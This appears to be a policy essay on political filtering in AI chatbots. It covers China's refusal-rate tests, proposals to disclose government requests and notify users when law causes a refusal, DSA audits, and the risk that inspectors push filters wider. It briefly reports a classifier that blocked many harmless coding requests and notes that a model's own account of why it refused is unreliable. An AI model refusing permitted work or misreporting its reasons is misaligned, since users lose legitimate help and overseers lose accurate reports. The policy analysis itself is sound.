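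The second test is a kind of at-most check, because a provider can't pass it by refusing every political question. The questions that the service should answer have to cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. The service must discuss these subjects while still avoiding forbidden content, which encourages the provider to steer answers as well as refuse questions.

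The 5% limit gives users little protection from a narrow filter. If 20 of the 500 questions in a question bank concern one subject, that subject makes up 4% of the bank. A service that refused every question about it, and no others, would normally pass.

Providers write their own question banks and can assess themselves or hire someone to do it, but officials also test the systems. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China was putting its own questions to companies' models, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An engineer at one company said the company had failed its first test without a clear explanation and had spent months adjusting its model.

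Widening a filter without announcing it would rarely breach these rules, which call for transparency in general but don't require providers to publish each change. A provider would run a far greater risk by quietly unblocking a forbidden subject than by quietly blocking a new one. The audits under these rules enforce political filtering, using fixed samples, pass marks and access to the people who built the system.

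### Publishing what governments ask for

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output. These disclosures would cover every stage, from training to regular checks after release. The Board also wants companies to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law.

Its other main proposal is that companies should tell users when a legal restriction, company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. If a chatbot refused to write a leaflet criticizing Thailand's king, for example, the user would learn whether the company was applying Thai law or its own policy.

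Meta, Google and X already publish figures on government requests, and since 2024 Meta has told users when such a request led it to remove their posts. Meta's Oversight Board had also asked the company to count requests that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's own rules. The difference matters because an official who persuades a company to enforce its own rules may never have to issue a legal order.

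The DSA requires part of what the Board proposes. An order from an EU government to remove specific illegal content must state its legal basis and reasons and cover no more territory than necessary. The service must tell the affected user about the order and report the number of such orders by country and type, though national criminal procedure can limit what it reveals. These duties apply only to formal orders from EU governments, so the reported numbers would not include a minister's telephone call or a demand from the Chinese or US government.

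AI companies could provide the user notices more easily for some layers than for others. When a classifier blocks a request, the company's software has a record of which classifier acted, and Anthropic's API already returns a category for most refusals. Anthropic could add a code for a legal order and the country that issued it. A refusal that the model learned in training leaves no such record, and the Board's tests showed that the model's own explanation is unreliable. A company could still disclose a request that had changed the training, but often couldn't say whether it had caused a particular refusal. If the model learned a country's speech restrictions from its training data, there may be no request to disclose.

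### Should governments audit filters?

The case for state audits is that governments can compel companies to undergo them. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get access, and voluntary access will probably be weakest at the companies with the most to hide. Companies under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) must admit an auditor every year and face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide revenue for violations. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, a penalty no university could have imposed, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

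A government can also protect people who have no bargaining power. A large customer may be able to negotiate a right to inspect a filter, but a student or a striking worker cannot. If the law requires a notice for every block, students and workers get that notice without having to ask.

The opposing argument is that whoever checks a filter can also press for a broader one. China's tests are the clearest example, but there are milder ones in democracies. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. In August 2025 a federal judge halted an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticized X, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports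 that Anthropic warned the FTC's current investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. A company under investigation might add a filter to please officials before anyone orders it to.

The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee similarly argued in July 2025 that the DSA forces American companies to censor speech worldwide. By the committee's account, an exercise at a Commission workshop labeled the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The Commission rejects the charge of censorship. The Act requires companies to consider free expression when they reduce risks, but also to address harm to "civic discourse", a term that leaves regulators a lot of discretion. A cautious company could meet that duty by refusing more political questions.

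Governments have caused filters to expand, while no state audit is known to have exposed a secret political filter in a chatbot. The comparison is a little unfair, since ChatGPT's first audit under the DSA has not begun. Still, it suggests that the power to inspect a system is less dangerous than the power to decide what it should refuse. A company that can be penalized only for undisclosed refusals can comply by removing the filter or disclosing it, but if the inspector can also penalize missing refusals, the company's safest response is to block more.

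Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require the largest services to take special measures during a serious threat to public security or health. The measures can last up to three months, with a possible extension of three more. The Commission has to publish its decision, and the company chooses the measures. Outsiders would therefore know that the Commission had intervened, but they might not learn which questions the company had stopped answering.
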